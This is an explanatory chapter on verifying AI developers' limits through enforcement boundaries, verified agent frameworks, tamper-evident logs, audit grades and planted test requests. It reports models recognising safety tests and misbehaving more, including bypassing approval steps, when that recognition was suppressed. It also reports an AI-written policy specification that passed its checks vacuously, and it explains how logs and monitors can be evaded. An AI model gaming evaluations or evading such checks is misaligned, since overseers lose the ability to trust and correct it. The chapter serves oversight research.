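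Some safety properties cannot be enforced. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, corrects earlier work on this point and distinguishes two reasons why a mechanism may fail. It may be unable to observe the relevant events, in which case a cleverer mechanism in the same place will also fail. Or it may have the information but lack the computing power to reach a decision. For example, a gateway might have to block any program that would eventually erase a disk if run. The gateway can see each program it forwards, but no gateway can determine in time, for every program, whether forwarding it is a violation.

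A monitor can enforce more rules if it can also suppress actions or insert its own, rather than only halt the system. Ligatti and colleagues proved that such monitors can enforce every reasonable rule in a class that includes all safety properties and some others.

Suppose an agent must send the auditor a copy immediately after every message it sends. A monitor that can only halt the agent has to let the message out before the copy exists, and the agent may then stop without sending the copy. A stronger monitor can hold the message until the copy is ready, or send the copy itself. Mail gateways could do this with existing technology. Holding messages back does not help with intent or leaks, because the monitor still has only the actions it observes as evidence.

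### Containment verification

An AI agent's model only produces text. Ordinary software around the model, called an agent framework, turns the text into actions, such as opening a file, and carries them out. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) treats this framework as the boundary and proves mathematically that it enforces a policy.

The proof starts from a fixed list of the kinds of action the framework accepts and treats the model as a source of arbitrary actions from that list. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, the model is declared as a procedure with no body, so the checker must allow for any action on the list, in any order. If the proof succeeds, it holds for every model, however capable or deceptive.

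The proof has two parts. Moon and Varshney write a simplified description of the framework and its policy, and prove that no sequence of actions can make it break the policy. They then prove that a more detailed version starts in a matching state, and that each of its steps corresponds to a step of the simplified version under the same action and leaves the two in matching states. The policy therefore holds for the detailed version at every step. The framework does nothing when a model requests a forbidden action.

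Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a minimal framework of about 100 lines. They gave it an interface with four kinds of action. The policy lets an agent read files only inside a designated folder, use only listed tools, and take no more than a set number of steps. AI models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked each path through the software in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Dafny also translated the verified code into Python, and the translated code rejected every forbidden action in their tests.

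The guarantee holds only if every effect an agent can have on the outside world passes through the verified software. Moon and Varshney call this condition effect exclusivity, which is the same as Anderson's complete mediation, and they assume it without proving it. A direct network connection would break it, and a flaw in the operating system could too. The choice of permitted actions matters just as much. If one of the permitted tools can run any command, the proof remains valid but provides almost no protection.

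Users must also trust Dafny, the policy, and the small piece of code that turns the model's text into an action. Moon and Varshney found that a policy can pass every check without checking anything. They ran their method on a second agent, which was supposed to read only approved documents. Their policy template had places to record files and tool calls, but not documents. When the AI that wrote the specification could also read the agent's source code, it left the record of tool calls empty. The rule that every recorded tool call must be on the approved list then held because no calls were recorded. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed three automatic tests of its quality.

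A developer could give a verifier the framework's code and the proof without revealing anything about the weights. The verifier would still have to read the policy closely and confirm that the developer runs this software and that its agents cannot bypass it. It is also unclear how well the method scales, because Moon and Varshney have not yet tried it on a large commercial framework with dozens of kinds of action.

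### Why no rulebook approves every safe program

Many agents write and run programs, so a boundary may have to decide from a program's text whether to allow it. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that no gatekeeper can do this perfectly.

The theorem makes three assumptions. The agent writes in a language that can express any computation, with no fixed limit on running time. The rule concerns what the program visibly does, not how it is written. And the gatekeeper must back each approval with evidence that a machine can check in a finite time. Under these conditions, any rulebook that keeps the gatekeeper from ever approving an unsafe program also keeps it from approving some safe ones. The proof relies on the construction behind Rice's theorem, a program that does something forbidden only if another program finishes.

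Pérez-Acle adds that the failure is one-sided for prohibitions, because running an unsafe program for long enough will reveal the violation, but some safe programs can't be confirmed safe however long they run. His example is a short program that searches for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and breaks the rule only if it finds one. The program is safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not settled in almost three centuries.

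He also shows how to build a safe program that a given sound rulebook fails to approve. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook approves it, and takes the forbidden action if it finds any. Approval would therefore make the program unsafe, so a sound rulebook never approves it, and the program searches forever without doing harm. The program needs to be only slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's evidence.

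A time limit makes the question answerable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation until the limit expires. But no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. A program could run the gatekeeper's check on its own code and then do the opposite of what the check predicts, which would make any early verdict wrong.

Pérez-Acle's simulations show how much the rate of wrongly blocked requests can vary, which the theorem doesn't specify. He tested a crude rule that approves a program only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it. Across every possible machine with three internal states, the rule wrongly blocked 28.1 per cent of the safe ones, and with five states it blocked 52.7 per cent. A similarly crude test for revealing a secret wrongly blocked 64.7 per cent with three states and 89.1 per cent with five.

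More careful methods did far better on the 483,641 possible programs of up to four instructions in a small test language. For the rule against the forbidden operation, they reached a verdict on 98.2 per cent of the programs and were never wrong. For the rule about the secret, they decided only 42.6 per cent of the programs whose correct answer was known. Agents don't write programs at random, so these figures don't predict how often a real boundary would block lawful work, but they do suggest that rules about secrets would block much more of it than rules about single forbidden acts.

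Limits A and B largely avoid the theorem's restriction because a boundary can enforce them while the program runs. The gateway can block a message to an unlisted address when the program tries to send it, so it need not predict whether the program will ever send one. The scheduler can likewise count a job's computation and stop the job at the cap. Pérez-Acle cites a result by Ray, for agents' tool calls, that a gate can enforce the safety rules whose permitted sequences it can recognise. This matches Schneider's result. Prediction is unavoidable when the permitted step is irreversible, such as publishing a model's weights.

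### Choosing where to put the boundary

For irreversible steps, Pérez-Acle recommends requiring something visible beforehand, such as a signed statement, instead of a promise about everything that will happen afterwards. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes how this could work for an agent deploying new software. The agent must first collect signed statements from a testing system, a code-review system and a security scanner. Each statement names the particular request and soon expires, so the agent cannot reuse an old one. A central hub checks the signatures and refuses the request unless the statements satisfy a fixed rule, for instance that two reviewers have approved and the scanner has found no critical flaw.

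The same design would suit releasing a model, with statements from a regulator and an outside tester. The hub can check who signed a statement, but not whether it is true. Salfeld-Nebgen also concedes that an agent can reach a harmful goal through a series of steps that are each legitimate.

Enforcing Limit A requires two boundaries, the scheduler and the weight store, which is the system that holds saved models. The scheduler can measure the computation each job uses, but its records alone don't show whether a job continued from saved weights. The weight store can record which weights each job loaded. Combining the two sets of records gives the total computation behind each model, provided that all the developer's weights are in the store.

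A network exit can also help protect weights by capping how many bytes leave, but the cap has to be tight. If the agents' ten million daily messages average 10 kilobytes, permitted traffic comes to 100 gigabytes a day. At that rate, someone could smuggle out a two-terabyte model in 20 days by hiding it in messages to listed addresses.

Some limits cannot be checked at any boundary. A request for 1,000 chips for a week looks the same whether the researcher wants to improve a spam filter or pursue a banned line of research. The idea behind the research may never cross a boundary, because colleagues can share it in conversation. A boundary could log what researchers and agents write, but someone would have to interpret the text, and Moon and Varshney exclude such judgements from what their method can prove. The table lists the main places for a boundary and the limits that can be checked at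 each.

| Boundary position | What passes through it | Limits visible there | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tool calls | Each tool an agent uses, with the details of the request | Use of listed tools and folders only; a maximum number of steps | What a permitted tool does afterwards; actions outside the agent framework |
| Network exit | Destination, size and time of each message | Limit B; a cap on bytes sent out | Secrets inside permitted messages; data that leaves on a drive |
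| Job scheduler | Requests for chips, and how long each job holds them | A permit for large jobs; a cap on chip time per job | The purpose of a job; its utilisation, unless someone measures it; chips outside the scheduler's control |
| Weight store | Requests to load, save or copy weights | Access by approved people and jobs only; limit A across several runs, together with the scheduler | Copies held elsewhere |
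| Release decision | A request to put a model into service, with signed evidence | No release without a permit and the required tests | Whether the evidence is true; use inside the company before release |
| None of these | Nothing relevant | None | Intent; the content of research ideas; whether a model's answers are honest; training on an undeclared cluster |

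## What a record of permitted and blocked actions proves

Suppose the developer in the running example has put a gateway at its network exit to enforce limit B. At the end of March, the developer hands the verifier the gateway's log, which has 310 million entries, one for each message the gateway permitted or blocked. According to the log, every permitted message went to a listed address. How much the log proves depends on who wrote it and whether a message could have left the facility without being logged.

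### Fixing the claim before reading the record

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the rule in professional assurance work that an auditor, before accepting a job, asks whether there are suitable criteria to judge by and whether the necessary evidence can be obtained. Likewise, before anyone reads a record, a claim about an AI agent must specify four things that "our agent is safe" leaves out: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes each of them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

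The claim "The developer keeps limit B" is little easier to check. A checkable version would be "Every message that the developer's agents sent outside the facility between 1 and 31 March went to an address on version 3 of the list." Naming the version stops the developer from making the claim true by adding an address to the list afterwards. The records could be the gateway's log, which the developer's own software writes, and the log of the network carrier, the telecoms company whose cables leave the building.

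Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts on a claim. A claim is "contradicted" if authentic records show that even one action it covers broke the policy. It is "supported" if there is evidence that the records include every action it covers, and every one of those actions complied. Otherwise it is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record.

The paper's example is an invented firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The firm requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment before the agent sends anything. The agent logs its actions, an authorisation server records approvals, and a mail gateway records deliveries. For one email, all three records agree on the recipient and on the attachment's hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes), so the email complied with the policy.

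For another email, the agent's log contains only a click on "confirm" in the chat window. The gateway delivered the email, but the authorisation server has no record of an approval. If the server's log is complete, this email alone contradicts the claim for the whole month. Approval is also missing for an email sent during an hour whose server log the firm lost in a storage migration. The verdict for that email is "undecidable", because the approval may have existed. In one period, the gateway delivered four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists only three. The extra email is also undecidable, because a person may have used the same account.

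Zhao and colleagues built the case as a teaching example and have not tested the method on real agents. The case still shows that a missing approval proves a violation only if the log that should contain it is complete, a condition that is easy to miss in practice.

### Two worlds with the same log

Zhao and colleagues prove that a log kept by the audited party alone can never support a claim of this kind. The proof assumes that the audited party may omit actions from its log but never records one that did not happen, and that an independent writer, such as the carrier, accurately records whatever passes through its equipment. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it never returns "supported" when the claim is false or "contradicted" when it is true.

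The proof compares two possible histories, or worlds. Applied to limit B, they could look like this:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages the agents sent | a and b, to listed addresses | a and b, to listed addresses; c, to an unlisted address over a maintenance line |
| Developer's log | a, b | a, b |
| Carrier's log | a, b | a, b, c |
| Limit B | Kept | Broken |

The developer's log is the same in both worlds, so a rule that uses only the log must return the same verdict in both. A sound rule can't return "supported", which would be wrong in World 2, or "contradicted", which would be wrong in World 1, so it must return "undecidable".

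For any history in which the developer complied, there is another that differs only by one violation, which the developer left out of the log. The two histories produce the same log, so the 310 million entries for March cannot support the claim that the developer complied, and neither could a longer log.

A single entry can contradict the claim that the developer kept the limit. If the log contains an authentic entry for a permitted message to an unlisted address, then that message left the facility. To support the claim, the verifier needs a record that would have included message c. The carrier's log is such a record if the maintenance line runs through the carrier's equipment, but not if the line belongs to another company. An outside record therefore needs complete mediation to show that the developer kept a limit, just as a boundary needs it to enforce one.

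The assumption that the developer never invents entries is reasonable for violations, since a developer has little reason to incriminate itself. It is less reasonable for refusals, because a developer that wants its boundary to look active can log refusals of requests that no agent made. In a log that only the developer writes, a refusal is therefore weaker evidence than an admitted violation.

### What refusals prove

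An authentic record of a refusal proves that the boundary blocked a particular request at a particular time. It does not show whether other messages left by another route.

The number of refusals is hard to interpret. If there are none, the agents may have obeyed the rule, or the boundary may have stopped blocking. The list of permitted messages can help, because a gateway that has stopped blocking but still logs will list any messages to unlisted addresses as permitted. If the log records only refusals, or if logging failed at the same time as blocking, the verifier cannot tell which happened without sending planted requests.

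A large number of refusals may mean that agents are trying to break the limit, or only that the rule is strict or out of date. For example, if the developer removes an update server from the list of permitted servers and one program tries to reach it every minute, the log records 1,440 refusals a day.

A likelihood ratio expresses how far a record should change the verifier's mind. It compares how probable the record is if the developer kept the limit with how probable it is if the developer broke it:

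likelihood ratio = P(record | limit kept) ÷ P(record | limit broken)

odds of compliance afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 means the record should not change the verifier's opinion. A ratio far above 1 favours the developer, and a ratio near 0 counts heavily against it.

As an illustration, suppose the gateway of a compliant developer blocks 40 messages on an average day, mostly because of outdated links and agents trying sites they may not use. A cheating developer runs the same agents but sends one agent's traffic over the maintenance line. That agent used to cause one refusal a day, so the gateway now averages 39. The verifier receives a day's log with 40 refusals and no permitted message to an unlisted address. If refusals occur independently at a steady rate, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly 40:

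P(40 refusals | average of 40) = 6.29 per cent

P(40 refusals | average of 39) = 6.22 per cent

likelihood ratio = 6.29 ÷ 6.22 ≈ 1.01

If the verifier was 90 per cent confident of compliance before reading the log (odds of 9 to 1), reading it raises that confidence to about 90.1 per cent (odds of about 9.1 to 1).

A longer log helps only in theory. Over 100 days, the expected total would be 4,000 for a compliant developer and 3,900 for a cheating one, and a total of 4,000 would give a ratio of about 3.6. But the verifier would have to know that a compliant developer's average is 40 rather than 39, and that average changes whenever the developer updates its agents. The cheating developer can also have an agent send one forbidden message through the gateway each day, which brings the average back to 40 and the ratio to exactly 1.

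A day with no logged refusals is stronger evidence of a fault when refusals are normally frequent. If agents normally cause 40 refusals a day, the chance of a day without any is about 4 in 10^18, so the boundary or its logging has almost certainly failed. If they normally cause one every ten days, about nine days in ten have none, so one such day is little evidence of failure.

Other records have much larger effects. A compliant developer never produces an authentic entry for a permitted message to an unlisted address, so such an entry gives a ratio of 0 and proves a violation. A second log can also change the odds considerably. Suppose the gateway's and the carrier's logs would match 95 per cent of the time if the developer complied, and 5 per cent of the time if it used the maintenance line. A match then gives a ratio of 19 and raises the verifier's confidence from 90 to 99.4 per cent.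 These percentages are invented, but they show why a log kept by a second party can be stronger evidence than another year of the developer's own log.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Before relying on a log, the verifier must know that nobody has altered it since. The usual protection is a hash chain, which takes three entries to illustrate:

1. 09:00, agent 7, listed address, permitted
2. 09:01, agent 12, unlisted address, blocked
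3. 09:02, agent 7, listed address, permitted

The logging software computes a hash, written H, for each entry together with the previous hash:

h1 = H(entry 1)

h2 = H(h1, entry 2)

h3 = H(h2, entry 3)

If someone deletes or edits the refusal in entry 2, the final hash no longer matches h3. But whoever controls the log can recompute the hashes after the change, so the verifier needs its own copy of h3 from before the change, called a checkpoint. The verifier should also record the number of entries. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening AI-designed genomes, points out that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a developer could delete entry 3 and present h2 as the latest hash.

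*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, by Schneier and Kelsey in the late 1990s, describes a log protected by a secret key that changes with every entry. After using the key to authenticate an entry, the machine replaces it with the key's hash and erases the old key. A trusted machine elsewhere keeps the first key and can recompute the rest. An intruder who takes over after entry 1,000 finds the key for entry 1,001 but cannot work backwards to the earlier keys, so any forgery of the first 1,000 entries will fail the trusted machine's check.

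Schneier and Kelsey's logging scheme protects entries written before an attacker takes control of the machine. They state that nothing can protect entries written after that. But a developer under suspicion controls its own logging machine from the first entry and can keep a copy of every key.

The same problem limits more recent tests. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), researchers tampered with a keyed hash chain in five ways, 100 times each, and the check detected all 500 attempts. But the simulated attacker did not have the key, which a developer running its own log would have. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) raises a similar objection to Amazon's CloudTrail, a log of activity in the company's cloud. CloudTrail's protection depends on trusting Amazon, so it is unsuitable for disputes to which Amazon is a party.

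Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume from the start that the party keeping the log is dishonest, which fits the verifier's situation better. The logger must regularly send signed checkpoints to outside auditors and answer their challenges. To keep the answers short, the logger arranges the hashes in a tree, a structure known as a Merkle tree. In simplified form, the three entries give:

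a = H(entry 1), b = H(entry 2), c = H(entry 3)

root = H(H(a, b), c)

The root is the checkpoint. To prove that the refusal is in the log, the developer supplies entry 2 and the hashes a and c. The verifier computes b from entry 2, combines it with a and then with c, and compares the result with the root it already holds. The verifier does not need to see entries 1 and 3, which helps when they contain customers' data.

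Proving that one event is in a log of 80 million could take 800 megabytes of data with a hash chain, but took 3 kilobytes with Crosby and Wallach's tree. In 2009, their prototype logged 1,750 events per second on a single processor core. Ten million messages a day is about 116 per second, so the computing required is no reason to avoid using a tree.

Auditors can also demand proof that Friday's log contains everything in Monday's log, unchanged and in the same order. This prevents the developer from returning to an earlier state and rewriting the history from there. A dishonest logger might still show different logs to different auditors, so the auditors need to compare checkpoints with one another. They also need to carry out the audits, because Crosby and Wallach point out that tampering goes undiscovered if the logger knows which checkpoints nobody will examine. According to *NovaFabric*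 (2026), the method works at internet scale in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites.

All of this protects the integrity of entries after they are written, but it doesn't ensure completeness, meaning that nothing was left out. If the developer never logs message c, the hashes, signatures and checkpoints are computed from the remaining entries, and every check succeeds. Zhao and colleagues prove this as a consequence of the two-worlds argument.

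### Matching every attempt to an outcome

A boundary can reveal some omissions from its record by logging each request twice, once when it arrives and once when the boundary permits or blocks it. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes a format for doing this when an AI system declines to produce text or images. The same logging would also work for a network gateway.

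The system creates an "ATTEMPT" record before any safety check begins, so that it cannot wait for the result before deciding whether to log the request. Each attempt must later have exactly one outcome: "DENY", "GENERATE" or "ERROR". The system signs the records and registers them with an outside service, which returns receipts. An auditor then matches them one to one. For limit B, with "permitted" in place of "generated", a day's totals might be:

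10,000,000 attempts = 9,999,950 permitted + 40 blocked + 10 errors

If the developer deletes the outcome of a forbidden message but leaves the attempt, the auditor can see that an outcome is missing. But the totals still balance if the developer logs neither. Kamimura acknowledges that this method alone cannot detect a system that bypasses logging entirely. The ten errors would also deserve attention, because a message might have left the facility before the gateway reported a failure.

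To protect privacy, the format stores a hash of each prompt instead of the prompt. Kamimura warns that someone with a list of likely prompts could hash each one and look for a match. Network addresses are shorter and easier to guess, so the hashes would hide little for limit B.

The proposal has no official standing. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. T. Kamimura of the VeritasChain Standards Organization wrote it as an individual submission for an IETF working group to discuss. Its intended status is "informational", meaning it is not intended to become a standard. Version 03 dates from August 2026 and expires on 3 February 2027.

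Logging can also fail while the gateway goes on forwarding messages. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) guards against this by making the record a condition of the action, so the boundary denies any action for which software outside the model has not produced evidence. This protects against a misbehaving agent, but less so against a developer that owns the boundary and can switch the condition off.

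### Self-written records compared with an outside ledger

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a second writer adds to the record of an agent's actions. They worked with agent frameworks, which they call harnesses. A harness usually writes the only record of what its agent did.

A review of sixteen frameworks found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three keep a log that their own software can only add to, and the other thirteen keep no such log. A language model reached these verdicts by reading the source code. A model from another company also found no adequate framework and agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts, but human annotators did not check this finding.

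For the main test, the researchers added a hash chain to aider, a framework for programming agents, and made aider falsify its record while writing it. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, as expected, because nobody had altered the records after aider wrote them.

The researchers also kept a ledger outside the framework. A proxy, a program through which all traffic with the model had to pass, logged every request and reply. Other software logged each program the agent started and each file that changed. The researchers then compared the ledger with the framework's record. Entries missing from the record were omissions, and entries found only in the record were fabricated or altered. This comparison flagged all 28 falsified records.

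Dai and colleagues call this the easiest of their tests, because they knew in advance what was false. In a harder test, they fixed the comparison rules before making 84 new runs, then changed one item in copies of 66 records. The comparison found 64 of the changes and reported no fabrication in any of the 84 originals. In an earlier set, it detected 109 of 115 altered records, but the false-alarm results were less convincing. It flagged 37 of the 115 originals under the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand, and one under exemptions they wrote partly after reading the records.

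The ledger also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used framework, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model requests three at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Its records looked complete, but in 19 of 28 runs they lacked tool calls for this or a related reason.

Without a second record for comparison, examiners could not reliably identify altered records, even by reading carefully. When shown altered and original records separately, one AI examiner flagged 49 per cent of the altered records and 5 per cent of the originals. Another flagged 85 per cent of the altered records, but also 42 per cent of the originals. Human annotators, deciding by a majority of three, flagged 37 per cent of the altered records and 10 per cent of the originals.

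Where the second writer is placed also matters. In 14 runs, the researchers had software change any failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the framework's record. The ledger of model traffic then contained the same false result. The log of programs still held the test's own failure code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed. For limit B, this is a reason to record messages where they leave the building rather than where the agent asks to send them.

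The comparison can also be fooled by someone who knows its rules. An AI attacker with access to the rules and the ledger failed in all 65 attempts to insert newly written text undetected, but succeeded in all 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence. After the researchers changed one line in a stricter version of the check, the attacker failed in all 50 further attempts. That version raised false alarms on 2 of 21 unaltered records from one framework.

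The experiments were small, covering five frameworks and fourteen tasks of at most seven minutes each. More importantly for a verifier, they depend on the ledger's operator being honest. An AI developer that ran both its agents and the ledger could falsify both. Dai and colleagues partly address this by retrieving the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, which matched the ledger byte for byte. A firm that rents its model from another company can offer a verifier such copies. OpenAI and Anthropic provide their own models, so their copies would be another record written by the company being audited. The carrier remains a better source for a second record for limit B, because it can record where messages go without reading them.

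### Grading the auditor and the evidence

Calling a record or an auditor independent can mean several things. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose an audit protocol with three scores from 0 to 3. The first covers who controls the auditor. The second covers the models, tools and other components the auditor shares with the system under audit (the "substrate"). The third covers who could have falsified the evidence without being detected.

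| Grade | Control of the auditor | Shared components | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model version, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | Different model family, vendor and tools; at most a shared cloud | Signed logs with checkpoints that outsiders hold |
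| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No shared AI components, and a separate route to the data | Records from hardware that attests which code produced them |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores. If a regulator appoints an auditor, and the auditor uses the developer's own model to read the agent's account of itself, the scores are 3, 0 and 0, so the grade is 0. Apollo's assessment of whether OpenAI's models have attempted subversion depends on OpenAI's records. Unless outsiders hold checkpoints for those records, the evidence score, and therefore the overall grade, is at most 1, however independent Apollo is.

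The score for shared components matters because a verifier with 310 million entries may want AI models to read them. Models with the same weaknesses tend to miss the same things. For n reviewers whose errors have a correlation of ρ, Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate the equivalent number of independent reviewers as:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, this never exceeds two, no matter how many reviewers the verifier adds. For limit B, a short program that compares each address with the list avoids the problem, as long as it does not read the log through the developer's tools.

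Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how often audits with different scores would find a fault that the agent had missed. A company's internal team that uses the same model family and provider-controlled logs would find and report 5.9 per cent of the faults in two classes, and none in the other two. The 5.9 per cent depends on values they assumed, and ranges from 2.0 to 15.7 per cent under other plausible values. The zeros follow from a simpler assumption, that faults in those two classes leave no trace an auditor can use unless the log is tamper-evident.

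The overall grade can also mislead. In the same model, an internal team with top scores for components and evidence has an overall grade of only 1, but in the worst case it does better than an audit that scores 2 throughout (51.6 per cent against 45.8). A verifier should therefore ask for all three scores.

Even the highest evidence score does not show that a record is complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that fingerprinted public web pages with software that stopped reading at 8,388,608 bytes. The software returned exactly that many bytes for 74 addresses, so those fingerprints may have been correct but covered only the first part of each page. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore require every important record to include whether the observation finished, its intended scope, and what it left out and why. Under that rule, if the maintenance line bypassed limit B's gateway, the gateway's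 log would have to list the line as an exclusion.

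## Testing a boundary with planted requests

A verifier that only reads the gateway's log doesn't know which requests the gateway should have blocked. If the verifier also plants prohibited requests of its own, it knows that each one that gets through is a failure.

For limit B, the verifier could use an account inside the facility to send messages to unlisted addresses that it secretly owns. It can then see for itself whether a message got out, and compare this with the developer's log:

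| Message arrives | Entry in the gateway's log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Blocked | The gateway and the log both worked |
| No | None | Something stopped the message, but the log is incomplete |
| Yes | Permitted | The gateway failed and logged the message correctly |
| Yes | None | The message bypassed the gateway, or the developer left it out of the log |

The test covers only the routes the verifier uses, so planted messages sent through the gateway can't reveal a maintenance line that the verifier doesn't know about.

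### How many planted requests are enough

Suppose the gateway lets prohibited requests through at random, at a failure rate p. The chance that it blocks all n planted requests is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which a perfect result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the gateway blocks all 300 planted requests, the upper bound is 0.99 per cent. If it blocks all 3,000, the bound is 0.10 per cent. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the test can't show that.

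At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, the gateway would let through about 10 of every 10,000 prohibited requests. At 40 refusals a day, as in the earlier example, it handles 10,000 such requests in about eight months. Since a single message to an unlisted address breaks limit B, 3,000 tests without a failure are weak evidence that the developer kept the limit for the whole period.

Stronger claims need far more tests. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 10,000 prohibited requests gets through, the verifier needs about 30,000 planted requests, all blocked. At that rate, there is still a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 10,000 real attempts succeeds. Showing with the same confidence that this chance is below 5 per cent would take about 584,000 planted requests, again all blocked. Software can send that many, but they would outnumber the real attempts by 58 to 1 and be easy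 to notice.

If one of 300 planted requests gets through, the verifier can use the Clopper-Pearson method, which gives an exact bound. It finds the failure rate at which there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing one failure or none:

(1 − p)^300 + 300p(1 − p)^299 = 0.05

p ≈ 1.57 per cent

Statistical software often reports a two-sided 95 per cent interval instead, whose upper end is 1.84 per cent, so a verifier should state which it used. It should also fix the number of tests in advance. Otherwise it could keep testing after a failure until the bound looked acceptable. After one failure, reaching a bound of 1 per cent would take 473 requests in total.

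For limit B, the failure is more useful than the new bound. It proves that the gateway can let a prohibited message out and gives the developer a specific fault to fix. After the repair, the verifier has to start counting again, because the earlier results came from different software.

### Sampling permitted messages

Planted requests show how the gateway treats prohibited messages during the test. They do not reveal past violations, which would be among the permitted entries in the log. Checking Limit B does not require a sample, because a program can check every address in the March log. Sampling matters when a person has to read the messages, for example to check whether any sent to listed addresses contain pieces of a model's weights.

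Suppose ten of the permitted messages are violations, and the verifier reads a random fraction f of them all. The chance of missing all ten is about (1 − f)^10. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

If there were ten violations, the verifier would have to read 26 per cent of the March messages, or about 80 million. It would have to read 95 per cent if there were only one violation, and 0.3 per cent if there were a thousand. A reviewer who overlooks a fifth of the violations in the messages they read would need to read 32 per cent to have the same chance of finding at least one of the ten.

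Finding no violations in a sample of 300 messages would support the claim that less than 1 per cent of all messages are violations. But a sample of that size would have only about one chance in 100,000 of containing any of the ten.

The verifier must also choose the messages itself, at random, after the developer hands over the log's root hash. If the developer knew the choice earlier, it could alter those entries before committing to them. Picking whole days at random would be more convenient than picking single messages, but much less effective if the violations are close together. If all ten happened on one day in March, the verifier would need to read 30 of the month's 31 days.

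### Weak spots and recognisable tests

The formulas for planted requests assume that each request has the same chance of getting through and that the results are independent. Both assumptions are often false for software. A program that checks addresses against a list will normally treat the same address the same way every time, so sending 300 identical messages to one address amounts to a single test.

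Suppose the gateway checks every message correctly except those sent by an old file-transfer method, which it always lets through. If one in 1,000 prohibited requests uses this method, and the verifier's 300 planted requests have the same mix, there is a 74 per cent chance that none of them uses it. The verifier would then correctly report a failure rate below 1 per cent, since the average rate is 0.1 per cent. But anyone who knows about the fault can use the old method every time and never be blocked.

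A verifier can partly guard against this by testing each method, route and type of message separately. Testing 20 categories with 300 requests each would take 6,000 requests. The verifier can also hire skilled attackers to look for categories it hasn't thought of. But as Anderson warned in 1972, a failed attack doesn't show that a system is secure.

A dishonest developer can also defeat the test by recognising planted requests. They might come from an account that does no other work, arrive only during an audit, or go to addresses that nobody else uses. Suppose the developer recognises a share r of them, blocks every one it recognises, and treats the rest like real requests. The upper bound on the failure rate for real requests becomes roughly:

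3 ÷ (n(1 − r))

With 300 planted requests, the bound rises from 1 per cent to 2 per cent if the developer recognises half of them, and to 10 per cent if it recognises nine-tenths. If it recognises them all, the test provides no information about real requests. The verifier usually doesn't know what share the developer recognises, so it can't correct for it.

The verifier can make planted requests harder to recognize by spreading them over several months and sending them from accounts that also do ordinary work. The best disguise is probably a copy of a real message with only the address changed. But the verifier needs real messages to copy, and the developer may withhold them to protect its customers' privacy.

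### Models that can tell they are being tested

Evidence from 2026 suggests that realistic tests are hard to write. In June, Anthropic released a model in two versions with the same weights: Claude Fable 5 for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for selected partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), recent models can easily tell many of the company's tests from at least some kinds of real use.

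In one test, a machine was about to fill a prescription for the blood thinner warfarin at ten times the normal dose, with no pharmacist on duty. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 called the situation "a classic agentic safety test" and tried to work out the correct behaviour for the test.

Models don't always write down such suspicions, so Anthropic measured them in three other ways. It used probes to look for signs of suspicion in the model's activations, had a second system translate the activations into words, and asked the model afterwards how likely it was that the conversation had been a test. All three methods showed high rates of recognition. The rates were lowest for scenarios built from Anthropic staff's real programming sessions. The probes gave those scenarios about the same scores as real sessions, but the other two methods still showed a difference. The model also recognized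 tests more often when the scenario was more suspicious, such as a request to buy weapons-grade nuclear material.

The three measures agreed only weakly, so they don't give a single reliable rate. They do support building planted requests from real traffic, but they suggest that even requests built this way may not be completely disguised.

Anthropic also tested whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In 200 scenarios, the company suppressed three activation patterns linked to recognising tests. Suppressing one of them made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more, including by bypassing steps that required approval. But suppressing unrelated patterns sometimes increased misbehaviour by a comparable amount, so reduced recognition may not have been the cause.

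Similar concerns apply to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that when researchers tested Astra, it could detect about half the time that it was being tested.

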